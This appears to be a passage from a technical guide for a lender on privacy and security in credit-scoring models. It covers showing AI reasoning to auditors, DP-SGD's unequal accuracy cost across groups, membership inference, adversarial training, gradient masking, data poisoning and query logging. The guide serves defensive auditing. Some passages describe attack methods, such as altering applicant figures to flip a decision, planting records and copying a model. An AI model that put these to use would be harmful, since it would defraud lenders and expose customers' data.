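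The public also has an interest in oversight. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three uses for oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterwards. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) includes financial services among the high-stakes settings for AI agents. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that models shouldn't become less open to scrutiny in order to become more capable. These are strong reasons to let somebody independent see the reasoning, but they don't require showing it to every user.

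| | Full display | Summaries | Access for vetted auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting an answer | Ruth can check every statement | Ruth can check only what the summary keeps | Ruth depends on an auditor to find the error |
| Outside research | Open to anyone | Open to anyone, but on less evidence | Open only to approved people |
| Distillation | Gives a competitor the best training data | Makes direct training much less effective; reconstruction recovers some of the loss | Gives competitors little, unless an auditor leaks it |
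| Personal data | Reaches every reader | Reaches readers if the summary repeats it | Reaches auditors and stays in storage |

Providers could also show a rewritten version of the reasoning. Ding and colleagues remove a model's asides to itself and reorder its intermediate conclusions, which keeps the information but makes the text less useful for training another model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a much larger effect on school maths problems. One student model scored 74.9% after training on the original reasoning, 13.6% after training on the rewritten version, and 6.1% after training on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues object that an attacker can ignore the displayed reasoning and reconstruct the reasoning from the answers. Rewriting also moves the text further from whatever produced the answer, so an auditor would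 still need the original.

The lender would do better than any of these displays by showing Ruth the income the assistant extracted, €2,400, with the payslip lines it came from and a button to dispute it. That gives her what she needs to contest the figure without reproducing the rest of her bank statement. The lender can keep the full reasoning for a limited time, under the same protection as the statements, and let an auditor read a sample.

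Before showing applicants any reasoning or summaries, the lender should test whether the assistant discloses other customers' data. It should put invented records for two customers in the assistant's files, ask ordinary questions as a third customer, and count the disclosures separately in the answers, the summaries and the full reasoning. The auditor can test the reasoning's faithfulness by altering documents. If the deductions on a payslip are changed from €500 to €300, the income should rise from €2,400 to €2,600. If the reasoning mentions the new deductions but the assistant still answers €2,400, the answer didn't come from the reasoning.

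## Training with differential privacy and checking which groups lose accuracy

If Test 1 shows that outsiders can tell who was a customer, the lender can retrain its scoring network with DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). This gives every training record the same ε, but it can reduce accuracy far more for some groups than for others.

### How DP-SGD works

A network normally learns in small steps. The software takes a random batch of records, uses gradients to work out how to reduce the loss on that batch, changes the parameters slightly, and repeats this thousands of times. A training gradient gives the slope of the loss for each of the network's parameters, unlike the gradient in Ruth's letter.

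DP-SGD adds a cap and some noise to this process:

1. Draw a random batch of B records.
2. Calculate a separate gradient gᵢ for each record, and its norm ‖gᵢ‖, which is its overall length.
3. Clip each gradient by multiplying it by min(1, C ÷ ‖gᵢ‖), so that none is longer than C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every component, and divide by B.
5. Move the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.
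6. Update the running total for ε, and stop when the budget runs out.

After clipping, Karl's record can change the sum in step 4 by at most C, and the noise is large enough to make a change of that size hard to detect. More noise (a larger σ) lowers ε, and more training steps raise it.

Clipping shrinks only gradients with a norm above the threshold C, which tend to come from records that the network fits badly. Suppose a batch of 100 has 90 records from a majority group, each with a gradient of norm 1, and 10 from a minority group, each with norm 5. The minority supplies 50 of the total norm of 140, or 36%. With C = 1, each minority gradient shrinks to norm 1, so the minority supplies 10 of 100, or 10%. Every record in this batch then counts equally, and the badly fitted records lose the extra weight they had before clipping.

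Raising C to 5 would restore the 36%, but the noise would then be five times as large for everybody.

### The first evidence of an unequal cost

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, were the first to show that this happens in trained networks. In their clearest experiment, they cut the number of 8s in the MNIST training set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. An ordinary network recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. A network trained with DP-SGD at an ε of 6.23 still recognized 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

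They also tried the two parts of DP-SGD separately. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, and fell sharply only when both were used. A batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s, whose gradients were large because the network had not yet learned to recognize them. Clipping shrank those gradients until the noise could obscure them. Training for longer used up the privacy budget without closing the accuracy gap.

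Other tasks showed the same pattern. A network that classified faces by gender, trained on 29,500 photos of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned faces. A network that judged whether tweets were positive or negative, trained on 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, lost much more accuracy on the African-American English tweets. That task was partly artificial, because the researchers had added a telltale emoji to about 90% of the tweets to make them easier to learn. A network that sorted photos of plants and animals lost the most accuracy on the rarer classes, though it did well on reptiles, which were also fairly rare.

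In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, Xu, Du and Wu (2020) repeated the digit experiment with the same kind of network and a similar ε of 6.55. Their network's accuracy on the 8s fell from 93% to 25%, a loss of 68 percentage points, compared with 20 in the earlier experiment. One known difference is that they used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.01 instead of 0.05. How unequally groups lose accuracy therefore depends on more than ε, so an auditor can't look it up in a published study.

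### Why some groups lose more

The digit experiment suggests that small groups lose the most accuracy, but Xu and colleagues found two datasets where they did not. Adult is the US census data described earlier, and Dutch is a census dataset from the Netherlands. All figures except the record counts are percentages or percentage points.

| Data and group | Records | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Loss |
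|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digit 2 | 5,958 | 99.0 | 92.0 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, digit 8 | 500 | 92.9 | 24.9 | 68.1 |
| Adult, men | 30,527 | 76.1 | 68.7 | 7.4 |
| Adult, women | 14,695 | 91.2 | 88.4 | 2.8 |
| Dutch, men | 30,273 | 80.1 | 64.8 | 15.3 |
| Dutch, women | 30,147 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 4.7 |

In the Adult dataset, men lost more accuracy than women even though they were the majority. In the Dutch dataset, the two groups were the same size, and men again lost more, even though the model trained without differential privacy was more accurate for them. In every case, the group that lost more accuracy had larger gradients during training. A small group often has large gradients because few training examples come from it, but a large group can have them too if its outcomes are hard to predict.

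Xu and colleagues express this as a limit on the error in a group's average gradient for one batch:

error for group k ≤ C ÷ (bₖ × ε) + (1 ÷ bₖ) × Σ max(0, ‖gᵢ‖ − C)

Here bₖ is the number of the group's records in the batch, ε is the budget for this one step, and the sum runs over those records. The first term comes from the noise and the second from clipping. In the batch of 100, with C = 1 and ε = 1, the minority's limit is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1, while the majority's is about 0.01. With C = 5, the minority's limit falls to 0.5 and the majority's rises to about 0.06. The formula understates the harm from a high cap because it treats each gradient as a single number. In a real network, noise goes into every one of thousands of parameters, so raising the cap adds much more noise in total.

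*Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) reviews two further causes that later researchers have proposed. Tran and colleagues (2021) found that a group's distance from the decision boundary and the size of its input values both affect how much accuracy it loses. If the cutoff is 60 and the noise shifts scores by up to three points, it can change the decision for an applicant at 61 but not for one at 75, so more decisions will change in a group with many scores near 60.

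Esipova and colleagues (2022) argue that the minority group loses accuracy mainly because clipping changes the direction of the training step, and less because it makes the step smaller. Suppose the 90 majority gradients each have length 1 and point east, while the 10 minority gradients each have length 5 and point north. Without clipping, the sum is 90 east and 50 north, so the network moves about 29 degrees north of east. With clipping at 1, the sum is 90 east and 10 north, so it moves only about 6 degrees north of east. The clipped step leaves out most of what the network would have learned from the minority's records.

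Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, bring several of these causes together in one proof. In their upper limit on a group's error, the part due to privacy noise is proportional to

1 ÷ (Λ × γ × F)

Λ measures how much of the group's gradients remains after clipping, γ is the group's share of the training data, and F is the strength of the group's distinguishing features relative to the noise. If recent immigrants are 2% of the lender's customers and another group is 20%, this part of the limit is ten times as high for the immigrants, other things being equal. F can also vary within a group. In the paper's MNIST test, most of the digits that the private network misread were badly written, so the lender's model could lose accuracy for a customer with an unusual financial history, even one in a large group.

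The proof covers a simple two-layer network and synthetic data, and it puts an upper bound on the error without predicting it. It's more useful as a list of things to measure than as a forecast for the lender's network.

### Does better tuning remove the gap?

Most early studies tuned settings such as the learning rate on an ordinary network, then reused them for DP-SGD. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that this put DP-SGD at a disadvantage. When they tuned the settings for private training instead, the private networks were not necessarily less fair than ordinary ones. If that held generally, the lender could fix the problem with a few more training runs.

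Demelius and colleagues tested this on six datasets at an ε of 5. For each dataset, they trained an ordinary network with its best settings, a DP-SGD network with those same settings, and a DP-SGD network with settings chosen for it from up to 384 combinations. They then compared how much accuracy and AUC differed between two groups. AUC here measures how well the network ranks people (for a lender, those who repaid above those who didn't), not how well an attack works.

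| Dataset, task and groups | Effect of DP-SGD on the accuracy gap | Effect of DP-SGD on the AUC gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult: income, by sex | Wider; tuning narrowed it | No significant increase |
| LSAC: passing the bar exam, by sex | No significant increase | No significant increase |
| Compas: re-arrest, by sex | Wider; tuning removed the increase | Wider; tuning removed the increase |
| ACSEmployment: having a job, by difficulty seeing | No significant increase | Wider; tuning didn't help |
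| CelebA: gender in photos, by eyeglasses | Wider; tuning didn't help | Wider; tuning narrowed it |
| MNIST: common 2s against rare 8s | Wider; tuning didn't help | Wider; tuning didn't help |

Tuning improved overall accuracy on all six datasets, but it removed the added accuracy gap on only one of the four where DP-SGD had caused one. De Oliveira and colleagues had measured AUC rather than accuracy, which may explain part of the disagreement. However, Demelius and colleagues also re-examined the 2023 results and found that tuning hadn't improved the AUC gap on Adult there either. These findings contradict the stronger claim that tuning solves the problem. There is still a good case for tuning, because private networks with similar accuracy also had similar gaps, whereas reused settings gave erratic gaps.

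The choice of measure matters to a lender with a fixed cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 60 and private training lowers every recent immigrant's score by five points. The group's AUC doesn't change, because the ranking within the group stays the same, but the lender now refuses everyone in the group who would have scored between 60 and 64. Accuracy could also stay the same if the extra refusals included as many future defaulters as good payers. The lender should therefore also count how many good payers it refuses in each group.

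A narrow gap between groups can also be a bad sign. Demelius and colleagues cite work by Farrand and colleagues in which very strict privacy made results more equal only because it made the model's answers more random. For example, a network that approved everyone would have identical approval rates for all groups but would be useless.

Some work from 2026 asks whether the data itself decides if privacy helps or harms. Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, add noise to people's data before training, a different method from DP-SGD, and measure how well the best possible classifier could separate two outcomes within each group. If each outcome follows a bell curve, separability is

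d² ÷ (8 × (s² + η²))

where d is the distance between the averages for the two outcomes, s² is the natural variance and η² is the variance of the added noise. The table uses invented numbers, with a second group that is either slightly behind the first or well ahead of it.

| | No noise | Noise with η² = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First group (d = 4, s² = 4) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Second group, slightly behind (d = 1, s² = 0.3) | 0.42 | 0.10 |
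| Gap | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Second group, well ahead (d = 1, s² = 0.1) | 1.25 | 0.11 |
| Gap | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The second group's outcomes lie close together, so noise blurs them quickly. The gap grows if that group was already behind and shrinks if it was ahead, although both groups are now harder to classify. Nichani and colleagues use the term "free fairness" when a noisy model achieves a smaller gap at the same accuracy, but in this example the narrowing comes entirely from a loss to the better-off group. On real data, they found almost no change for Adult and a shrinking gap for a task built from MNIST.

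In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that, in general, nobody can predict whether the noise in artificial datasets made with differential privacy will widen or narrow the differences between groups. Given this and the six-dataset test, the lender can hardly avoid measuring the effect on its own customers.

### The same groups may need the protection most

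If DP-SGD makes scores less reliable for recent immigrants, dropping it could put their privacy at risk. A record with a long gradient has a large influence on the network, and the network is more likely to memorize it. The people who lose accuracy under DP-SGD may therefore also be the ones whose privacy is most at risk without it. The earlier finding by Shokri and colleagues that explanations returned some small groups' records especially often is consistent with this.

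An audit can put a number on this. The auditor trains many networks, some with a chosen record and some without, and checks how well a membership test tells them apart. The result gives a lower bound on the true ε:

ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) ÷ false-positive rate)

For example, if a test detects the record 31% of the time when it is present and falsely detects it 10% of the time when it is absent, ε is at least about 1.1.

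In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of audit on coloured MNIST digits, where 75% of each class had one colour and 25% had the other. The lower bound was 1.145 for a test record from the minority colour and 0.043 for one from the majority colour. At those values, an attacker who began at 50% could reach about 76% for the minority record and 51% for the majority one. The comparison used one planted record of each kind, and a low bound may only mean that the test was weak, so the result doesn't prove that majority records are safe.

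Modi and colleagues also tested a defence that removes records likely to be memorized during training. With the 75/25 split, it removed 3% to 4% of minority records and about 1% of majority ones. When the minority was only 0.5% of each class, it removed every minority record, so the network could neither leak those people's data nor learn from it.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, compared how exposed different groups are to a privacy attack with and without DP-SGD. They measured the attack's advantage over guessing for each group and took the difference between the most and least exposed groups. On MNIST, DP-SGD at an ε of 10 reduced that difference from 4.9 to 3.5 percentage points, and on Adult it fell from 0.42 to 0.27. DP-SGD therefore made protection more even across groups, but some inequality remained.

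An older style of audit produced the opposite result on the MNIST network, with the difference rising slightly from 2.5 to 2.6 points. That audit used one cutoff for all records, while Yang and colleagues gave each record its own. As with the attacks on photos described earlier, a single cutoff missed much of the leakage. The lender could draw the wrong conclusion about who benefits from privacy if it compares groups using a weak attack.

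### Remedies, and what they trade away

Xu and colleagues give each group its own cap, higher for groups whose gradients are often clipped. In the batch of 100, a cap of 5 for the minority and 1 for the majority would restore the minority's 36% share. The noise has to match the highest cap, C = 5, for both groups. The majority's records have only a fifth of the influence that this noise could hide, so they are better protected. If the overall ε were 5, the minority's would stay at 5 and the majority's would be about 1, so the method makes the groups' accuracy losses similar by giving them unequal privacy.

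Yang and colleagues do almost the reverse, lowering the cap for groups that contribute most to the updates because those groups are the most exposed. On MNIST, this reduced the difference in exposure from 3.5 to 2.9 points, but overall accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.6%. On Adult, it reduced the difference from 0.27 to 0.16 with almost no loss of accuracy. A lender that wants equal accuracy and equal exposure can't simply combine the two methods, because one raises the cap where the other would lower it.

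DPSGD-Global-Adapt, by Esipova and colleagues, scales all gradients down by the same factor to fit under the limit, instead of using group caps. In the earlier example, dividing everything by 5 leaves 18 east and 10 north, so the network still moves 29 degrees north of east. However, the majority's signal is now a fifth as strong, while the noise stays the same. Demelius and colleagues found that the method narrowed the accuracy gap on two of six datasets before tuning (Adult and CelebA) and on two after tuning (CelebA and MNIST). It seldom did harm, but they didn't find it reliable enough to count as a solution.

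Other methods adjust the cap during training, for instance by lowering C whenever few gradients exceed it. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can lower the cap too far. As the network learns the majority well, most gradients become short, so the method lowers the cap and severely shortens the long gradients that remain.

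Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the average of a set of numbers, of which 60% are 0 and 40% are 1. The right answer is 0.4. With a tiny cap, each number moves the estimate by the same small amount no matter how far away it is, so the estimate moves toward the majority value and ends up at 0. They fix this by setting a minimum for the cap. On two image collections, this raised accuracy on the worst-recognized class by more than 10 percentage points compared with a cap that had no minimum, and by 5 points compared with a constant cap. On the Adult and Dutch datasets, accuracy for both sexes was generally as good as or better than with the alternatives. They count DPSGD-Global-Adapt among the methods whose cap can shrink too far, which might explain some of its uneven results.

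A less technical remedy is to collect more data. Nichani and colleagues cite a proof by Mangold and colleagues that the difference in fairness between private and ordinary models shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of records, so twice the data would roughly halve it. The lender can't substitute copies of its existing records, because copying weakens privacy. If it included each recent immigrant's record five times, each person could have up to five times as much influence on the model, and the ε that applied to them could be five times as high. The lender needs records from new customers, which may take years to collect.

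The lender could also start with a network trained on public data and use DP-SGD only for the last stage of training. Xu and Chen cite work by Berrada and colleagues in which this greatly reduced the side effects of DP-SGD for image models, since a network that starts with useful knowledge needs fewer noisy steps. But the public and private images in such studies are often similar. When Xu and Chen rotated the private images by 67.5 degrees to make them less similar, one network's accuracy fell from 91% to 37%. They also proved that a poor match can make the result worse than training from scratch. Their rotation test measured overall accuracy, not differences between groups. The face network in the 2019 study was also pretrained on public photos, and it still lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces.

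| Remedy | Needs group labels during training? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher caps for groups with long gradients (Xu and colleagues) | Yes | More noise for everyone; weaker protection for those groups than for others |
| Lower caps for the most exposed groups (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | Can reduce accuracy; doesn't aim at equal accuracy |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | No | Helps on some datasets and not others |
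| Adjustable cap with a floor (Zhao and colleagues) | No | One more setting to tune; largest gains so far on images |
| More records | No, but the lender must know which groups are short of data | Slow |
| Starting from public data | No | Can fail if the public data differs from the lender's |

The lender should probably try the adjustable cap with a floor first. It needs no group labels during training, and it has been tested on tabular data, though only with logistic regression.

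### Group labels and the privacy cost of tuning

The lender needs group labels to check the result, even if the remedy works without them. To find out whether recent immigrants lose more accuracy, somebody has to know which customers are recent immigrants. Tuning can also depend on labels. If the lender tries ten floors for the cap and picks the one that works best for its worst-off group, it has used labels to build the network, even if the training software never uses them.

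These labels are often more sensitive than anything else in the file. A lender that never asked about ethnicity, disability or immigration status would have to start asking, possibly only for this check, and may need a legal basis to do so. It could ask past customers to volunteer the information, but those who do may differ from those who don't. Guessing from names or addresses is easier, but wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a real gap look smaller.

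If the lender gets labels, it should keep them apart from the training data and let only the testing team use them. Any label that the training software reads also needs protection. Xu and colleagues count how many gradients in each group exceed the cap, add noise to those counts, and include them in the total for ε.

Tuning also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the choice of settings depends on the customers' data. By simple addition, trying 20 settings with an ε of 1 each could bring the total ε up to 20. Reusing settings from a network trained without differential privacy doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can calculate a valid ε for what those settings reveal. The ε of 5 in the six-dataset test covers a single training run and leaves out the search for settings.

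Some search methods leak less. Papernot and Steinke analysed one that runs a random number of trials and keeps only the best result, and showed that the extra leakage can stay modest. Zhao and colleagues used this method and included its leakage in their totals. Their cap with a floor still did well at moderate and high values of ε, but its advantage was less consistent when ε was very small. Demelius and colleagues also cite tests by Xiang and colleagues in which attackers learned hardly anything from tuning in practical settings. The lender could reasonably conclude that the practical risk is small, but it shouldn't then advertise the ε of the final run as if it also covered the tuning.

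### The lender's checks

The lender should train an ordinary network and a private one on the same randomly chosen customers, choosing settings separately for each. If it reused the ordinary network's settings for the private one, it couldn't tell how much of any accuracy gap came from privacy and how much from bad tuning. It should then compare the two networks on customers held out from training and tuning.

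For each group, it should then record:

1. the number of people in the training data and in the test data;
2. accuracy at the cutoff of 60, for both networks;
3. the share of good payers refused and the share of defaulters approved, for both networks;
4. the result of Test 1, for both networks, using an attack that judges each record separately.

The lender should report each group's accuracy as well as the gaps between groups, because a gap can close when the better-off group's accuracy falls. The noise in DP-SGD is random, so the lender should also repeat the private training a few times to see how much the results vary. Those runs count towards ε if the lender acts on their results.

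All of this is uncertain when groups are small. Suppose the lender holds out 10,000 of its 50,000 past customers, including 200 recent immigrants.

| Group | People tested | Ordinary network correct | Private network correct | Loss | 95% confidence interval for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 200 | 84% | 78% | 6 points | 1 to 11 points |
| Everyone else | 9,800 | 86% | 85% | 1 point | 0.5 to 1.5 points |

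Both networks score the same people, so the interval depends on how many decisions changed. Say the private network gets 20 immigrants wrong whom the ordinary one got right, and 8 right whom the ordinary one got wrong. The standard error of the loss is

√(20 + 8 − (20 − 8)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.026

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 5 points, on each side of 6. The extra accuracy loss for immigrants is 6 − 1 = 5 points, with an interval from about 0 to 10. These results are compatible with anything from no extra harm to immigrants to very serious extra harm.

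The lender shouldn't call that a pass just because the interval reaches zero. It could test more people by training five networks, each without a different fifth of the customers. That would let it test all 1,000 or so recent immigrants in its records and shrink the interval to a little over 2 points on each side, but it would take five training runs instead of one and add to the privacy loss. Checking many groups can also produce false alarms. With 20 groups and no real differences, about one interval would exclude zero by chance. The lender should decide before the test which groups matter most and how large an accuracy loss it would accept.

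Even a precise result covers only people who got a loan. If the lender used to refuse most applicants who had recently immigrated, the few in its records probably had the strongest finances, and the private network may be less accurate for new immigrant applicants than it was for them.

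## Checking whether security measures and privacy protection weaken each other

Retraining with DP-SGD doesn't protect the model against the broker who tells clients which figure to misstate. The usual defence against small misstatements is adversarial training, which, used alone, can make it easier to detect that Karl's record was in the training data.

### Training on altered records

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to change the output. Suppose a past customer defaulted and the network scores their record at 57. If the slopes match Ruth's, adding €200 to the income and taking €200 off the monthly debt payments raises the score by 1.6 + 2.4 = 4 points to 61, at which the network would approve the loan.

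Adversarial training means training on deliberately altered inputs so that small changes do not flip the output. For each record, the software finds the permitted change that raises the loss most, makes that change, keeps the true outcome ("defaulted"), and adjusts the network to get the altered record right. The quantity it tries to reduce is the average, over all training records (x, y), of

max loss(x′, y), over every x′ within distance r of x

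Here x is the record, y is its outcome and r is the largest change the lender wants to withstand. Ordinary training fits the network to x alone, while adversarial training fits it to a neighbourhood around x, so each record has more influence on the result. Because this is done only for training records, the network's predictions may be much steadier around them than around other people's records, and an attacker can look for that difference.

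Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on three image collections. Their new attack alters a photo in the most damaging way and checks whether the network stays confident. The table gives the accuracy of their best membership attack, where guessing would give 50%. "Verified" training uses a calculated worst case instead of actual altered photos.

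| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Verified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 55.9% | 68.8% | 76.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 75.7% | Not tested on the full set |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 96% of altered training photos correctly but only 47% of altered new ones. Leakage also increased when the network had to withstand larger changes. The attack's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.7% as the maximum change per pixel went from 2 to 8 brightness steps (out of 255).

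The low figure for verified training on Fashion-MNIST fits the same explanation. Those networks classified at most 90% of their own training images correctly, so an attacker had little to detect. When Song and colleagues trained on only a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a network could fit closely, verified training raised the attack's accuracy from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

These are average accuracies at the best possible cutoff, so they don't show how many people an attacker could identify with confidence. The attack is still practical, because finding the most damaging change requires the slopes at the person's record, which a lender reveals by displaying gradients.

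### What newer tests confirm and limit

Two studies from 2026 find a similar conflict for model inversion. Both concern attackers who have a face-recognition network's parameters and try to reconstruct a recognizable face for each person in the training data. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, found that three privacy defences worked by making networks rely more on patterns that people can't see. These patterns don't produce recognizable faces, but tiny changes to an image can disrupt them. Each percentage point of reduced leakage went with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy on images altered by an attacker, depending on the size of the alterations, though the upper figure is very uncertain. To test the cause, they trained five networks normally and five to rely on invisible patterns. A separate classifier matched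 84% of reconstructions from the normal networks to the right person, compared with 6.5% from the others.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that weak testing was much of the reason adversarially trained networks at first seemed to leak less than this theory predicts. They changed the attack's loss function and made its steps ten times as large, which raised measured leakage for one well-regarded privacy defence from 10.5% to 69.2%. They also changed the classifier used to identify the reconstructed faces. The standard classifier recognized 43% of the faces reconstructed from one adversarially trained network, while a classifier that was itself adversarially trained recognized 90% of the same images.

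Neither study measures membership inference, and loan records have no obvious counterpart to a recognizable face. The results therefore matter to the lender mainly if it uses a face-recognition network to check identity photos and someone steals that network's parameters.

There is also evidence that membership leakage can be avoided. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) re-examines a leading attack that compares networks trained with and without a record. Standard measures against overfitting, or starting from an already trained network, greatly weakened the attack without reducing the networks' accuracy. This is consistent with the Fashion-MNIST result but doesn't prove that the same measures would work after adversarial training, which pushes a network to fit each record more closely. The lender should try them and rerun Test 1.

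### A stable decision can protect Ruth

Karl is at risk because the network is steadier around his record than around others. Steadiness helps protect Ruth's privacy. She would be refused at any monthly debt payment above about €230, so someone who knows her other figures and sees only the refusal learns little about her debts.

*Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a guarantee. Its system adds noise to many copies of an input, runs each through the model and returns the most common answer. It can then certify, with a small chance α of error, that every input within a distance R would get the same answer. An observer's advantage in telling the real input from any of those nearby inputs is at most α ÷ 2. In one experiment, the median range of possible values for a hidden attribute, given the answer, widened by about 27%. In another, the success rate of a face-reconstruction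 attack that used only the model's answers fell from 73% to 4%.

The last figure doesn't contradict Smith and colleagues, whose attackers had the parameters and didn't need to go through the service. An attack adapted to the smoothing might do better than 4%. The guarantee covers only a decision given without an explanation. If Ruth's letter adds exact Shapley values, they can reveal the €900 no matter how stable the refusal is. Jin and colleagues also found that their method doesn't stop a rival from copying the model through many queries.

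### Does DP-SGD make a network easier to fool?

Early experiments gave mixed results. *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that DP-SGD made networks easier to fool in some settings, but that privacy and robustness didn't seem to conflict when a lot of noise was added. In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger suspected that gradient masking made some of these networks look more robust than they were. Many attacks follow a network's gradients, or slopes, to find an input change that fools it. In gradient masking, training leaves most of these slopes at zero and a few enormous, so the attacks fail even though such changes still exist.

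They therefore added an attack that uses only the network's decisions, not its slopes. The table shows how often the attack's small alterations fooled two networks trained on handwritten digits. C is the cap on each record's gradient, and σ sets the noise.

| Training | LeNet network | Custom network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| DP-SGD, C = 1, σ = 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% |
| DP-SGD, C = 10, σ = 1.3 | 57.2% | 86.9% |
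| DP-SGD, C = 10, σ = 2 | 65.2% | 98.3% |

The custom network in the last row had looked fairly safe against a slope-following attack. (Cresswell cites this study's rise from 19% to 95% as one in membership inference, but the figures are for adversarial examples.) Slopes that mislead an attacker would also mislead Ruth if the lender showed them to her as an explanation.

The middle two rows have the same ε, because ε depends on σ and not on C, but the higher cap adds ten times as much noise. The lender may therefore be able to make a private network harder to fool by lowering the cap, without weakening anyone's privacy guarantee. With C = 1 and alterations twice as large, the custom private network was harder to fool than the ordinary one (70.9% against 83.2%). However, a low cap can reduce accuracy for small groups, as described earlier.

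In their 2026 analysis of two-layer networks, Xu and Chen give a reason why noise could do harm. It makes the network's weights grow in random directions, and large weights amplify any change to the input. In their upper limit on the loss under attack, the part due to noise is proportional, for inputs with a given number of features, to

r × s × √T ÷ m

where r is the size of the alteration, s is the noise added at each step, T is the number of training steps and m is the number of neurons per class. Keeping ε fixed over a longer run requires s to grow with √T as well, so doubling the steps doubles this part of the limit.

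The limit can rise without the actual loss rising, and their tests on real images provide little evidence about whether the loss does rise. At an ε of 3, small alterations to the images reduced accuracy from 97% to 95% on handwritten digits and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. The second drop is large, but the results include no ordinary network for comparison. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Song and colleagues tested fell to 0% accuracy, but under alterations twice as large.

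*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (Bu and Zhang, 2022) provides the best evidence that the conflict is avoidable. Bu and Zhang started with networks already trained on public images, normalized every record's gradient (which has the same effect as a very small cap), and varied the learning rate on CIFAR-10 at an ε of 2. The learning rate that gave the best ordinary accuracy, 92.7%, gave only 27.0% accuracy under attack. A much lower rate gave 89.5% ordinary accuracy and 81.0% under attack. Without differential privacy, the best accuracy under attack was 79.6%, so networks trained with and without it were about equally robust once each had a suitable learning rate. The attack used the model's gradients, so a lender repeating the experiment should add an attack that uses only the model's decisions.

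DP-SGD does the most damage when the cap is high and the noise is heavy. It does much less when the cap is low, the model is pretrained on public data, and the settings are chosen for accuracy under attack. All of this evidence comes from experiments on images.

### Planted records and borrowed mathematics

Differential privacy can help with another security problem, data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training records. A fraud ring might take out small loans and repay them so that the next network learns to rate applicants with the ring's profile as low-risk.

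This protection follows from the definition of differential privacy. If the network had a 1% chance of approving a particular fraudster, one planted record could raise that to at most 2.7% when ε is 1 and δ is negligible. With k planted records, the chance can grow by a factor of up to e^k, so three could raise it to 20%. With five or more, the limit exceeds 100%, so the definition gives no protection against a ring with 50 accounts. The cap in DP-SGD still limits how far each planted record can move the network, but the lender would have to test how much that helps.

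Researchers have also used the mathematics of differential privacy to certify that small changes to an input won't flip the output. Jin and colleagues describe PixelDP, which adds noise for this purpose. The "neighbours" it compares are two versions of one image, whereas Karl's guarantee compares two datasets, with and without him. Bu and Zhang point out that such a certificate gives no guarantee for individual training records. An auditor who finds an ε in a supplier's security documents should ask whether it limits the effect of changing an input or the effect of including a person's data in training.

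The lender can combine DP-SGD with adversarial training, but Cresswell warns that this takes far more time and memory and needs careful privacy accounting. If the software makes ten altered versions of Karl's record and caps each version's gradient at C separately, his record can move a training step by up to 10C instead of C. The software should combine the ten gradients before applying the cap.

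### What a query log has to contain

Neither kind of training stops a rival from copying the network, so the lender also wants to watch for suspicious queries. That requires logging who asked what, which creates another store of personal data, including data on people who never got a loan. Jin and colleagues list telemetry logs among the places where an outsider could see a person's result.

How much the lender must keep depends on the pattern it hopes to find.

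| Pattern | What the log needs | Deleted after 7 days | Pseudonyms instead of names | Daily totals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account sends many applications | Account and time | Finds bursts | Works | Shows a large surge, but not whose |
| Someone resubmits the same figures with one change | Figures, or codes that match them | Finds quick repeats | Works | Fails |
| Someone narrows in on the cutoff | Figures and decisions, in order | Finds quick searches | Works | Fails |
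| Many accounts work together | Figures, plus shared network or device details | Misses slow attacks | Works if the shared details get consistent codes | Usually fails |

If a rival spread 1,000 applications over 50 accounts and 100 days, a seven-day log would hold about 70 of them, one or two per account, and nothing would stand out.

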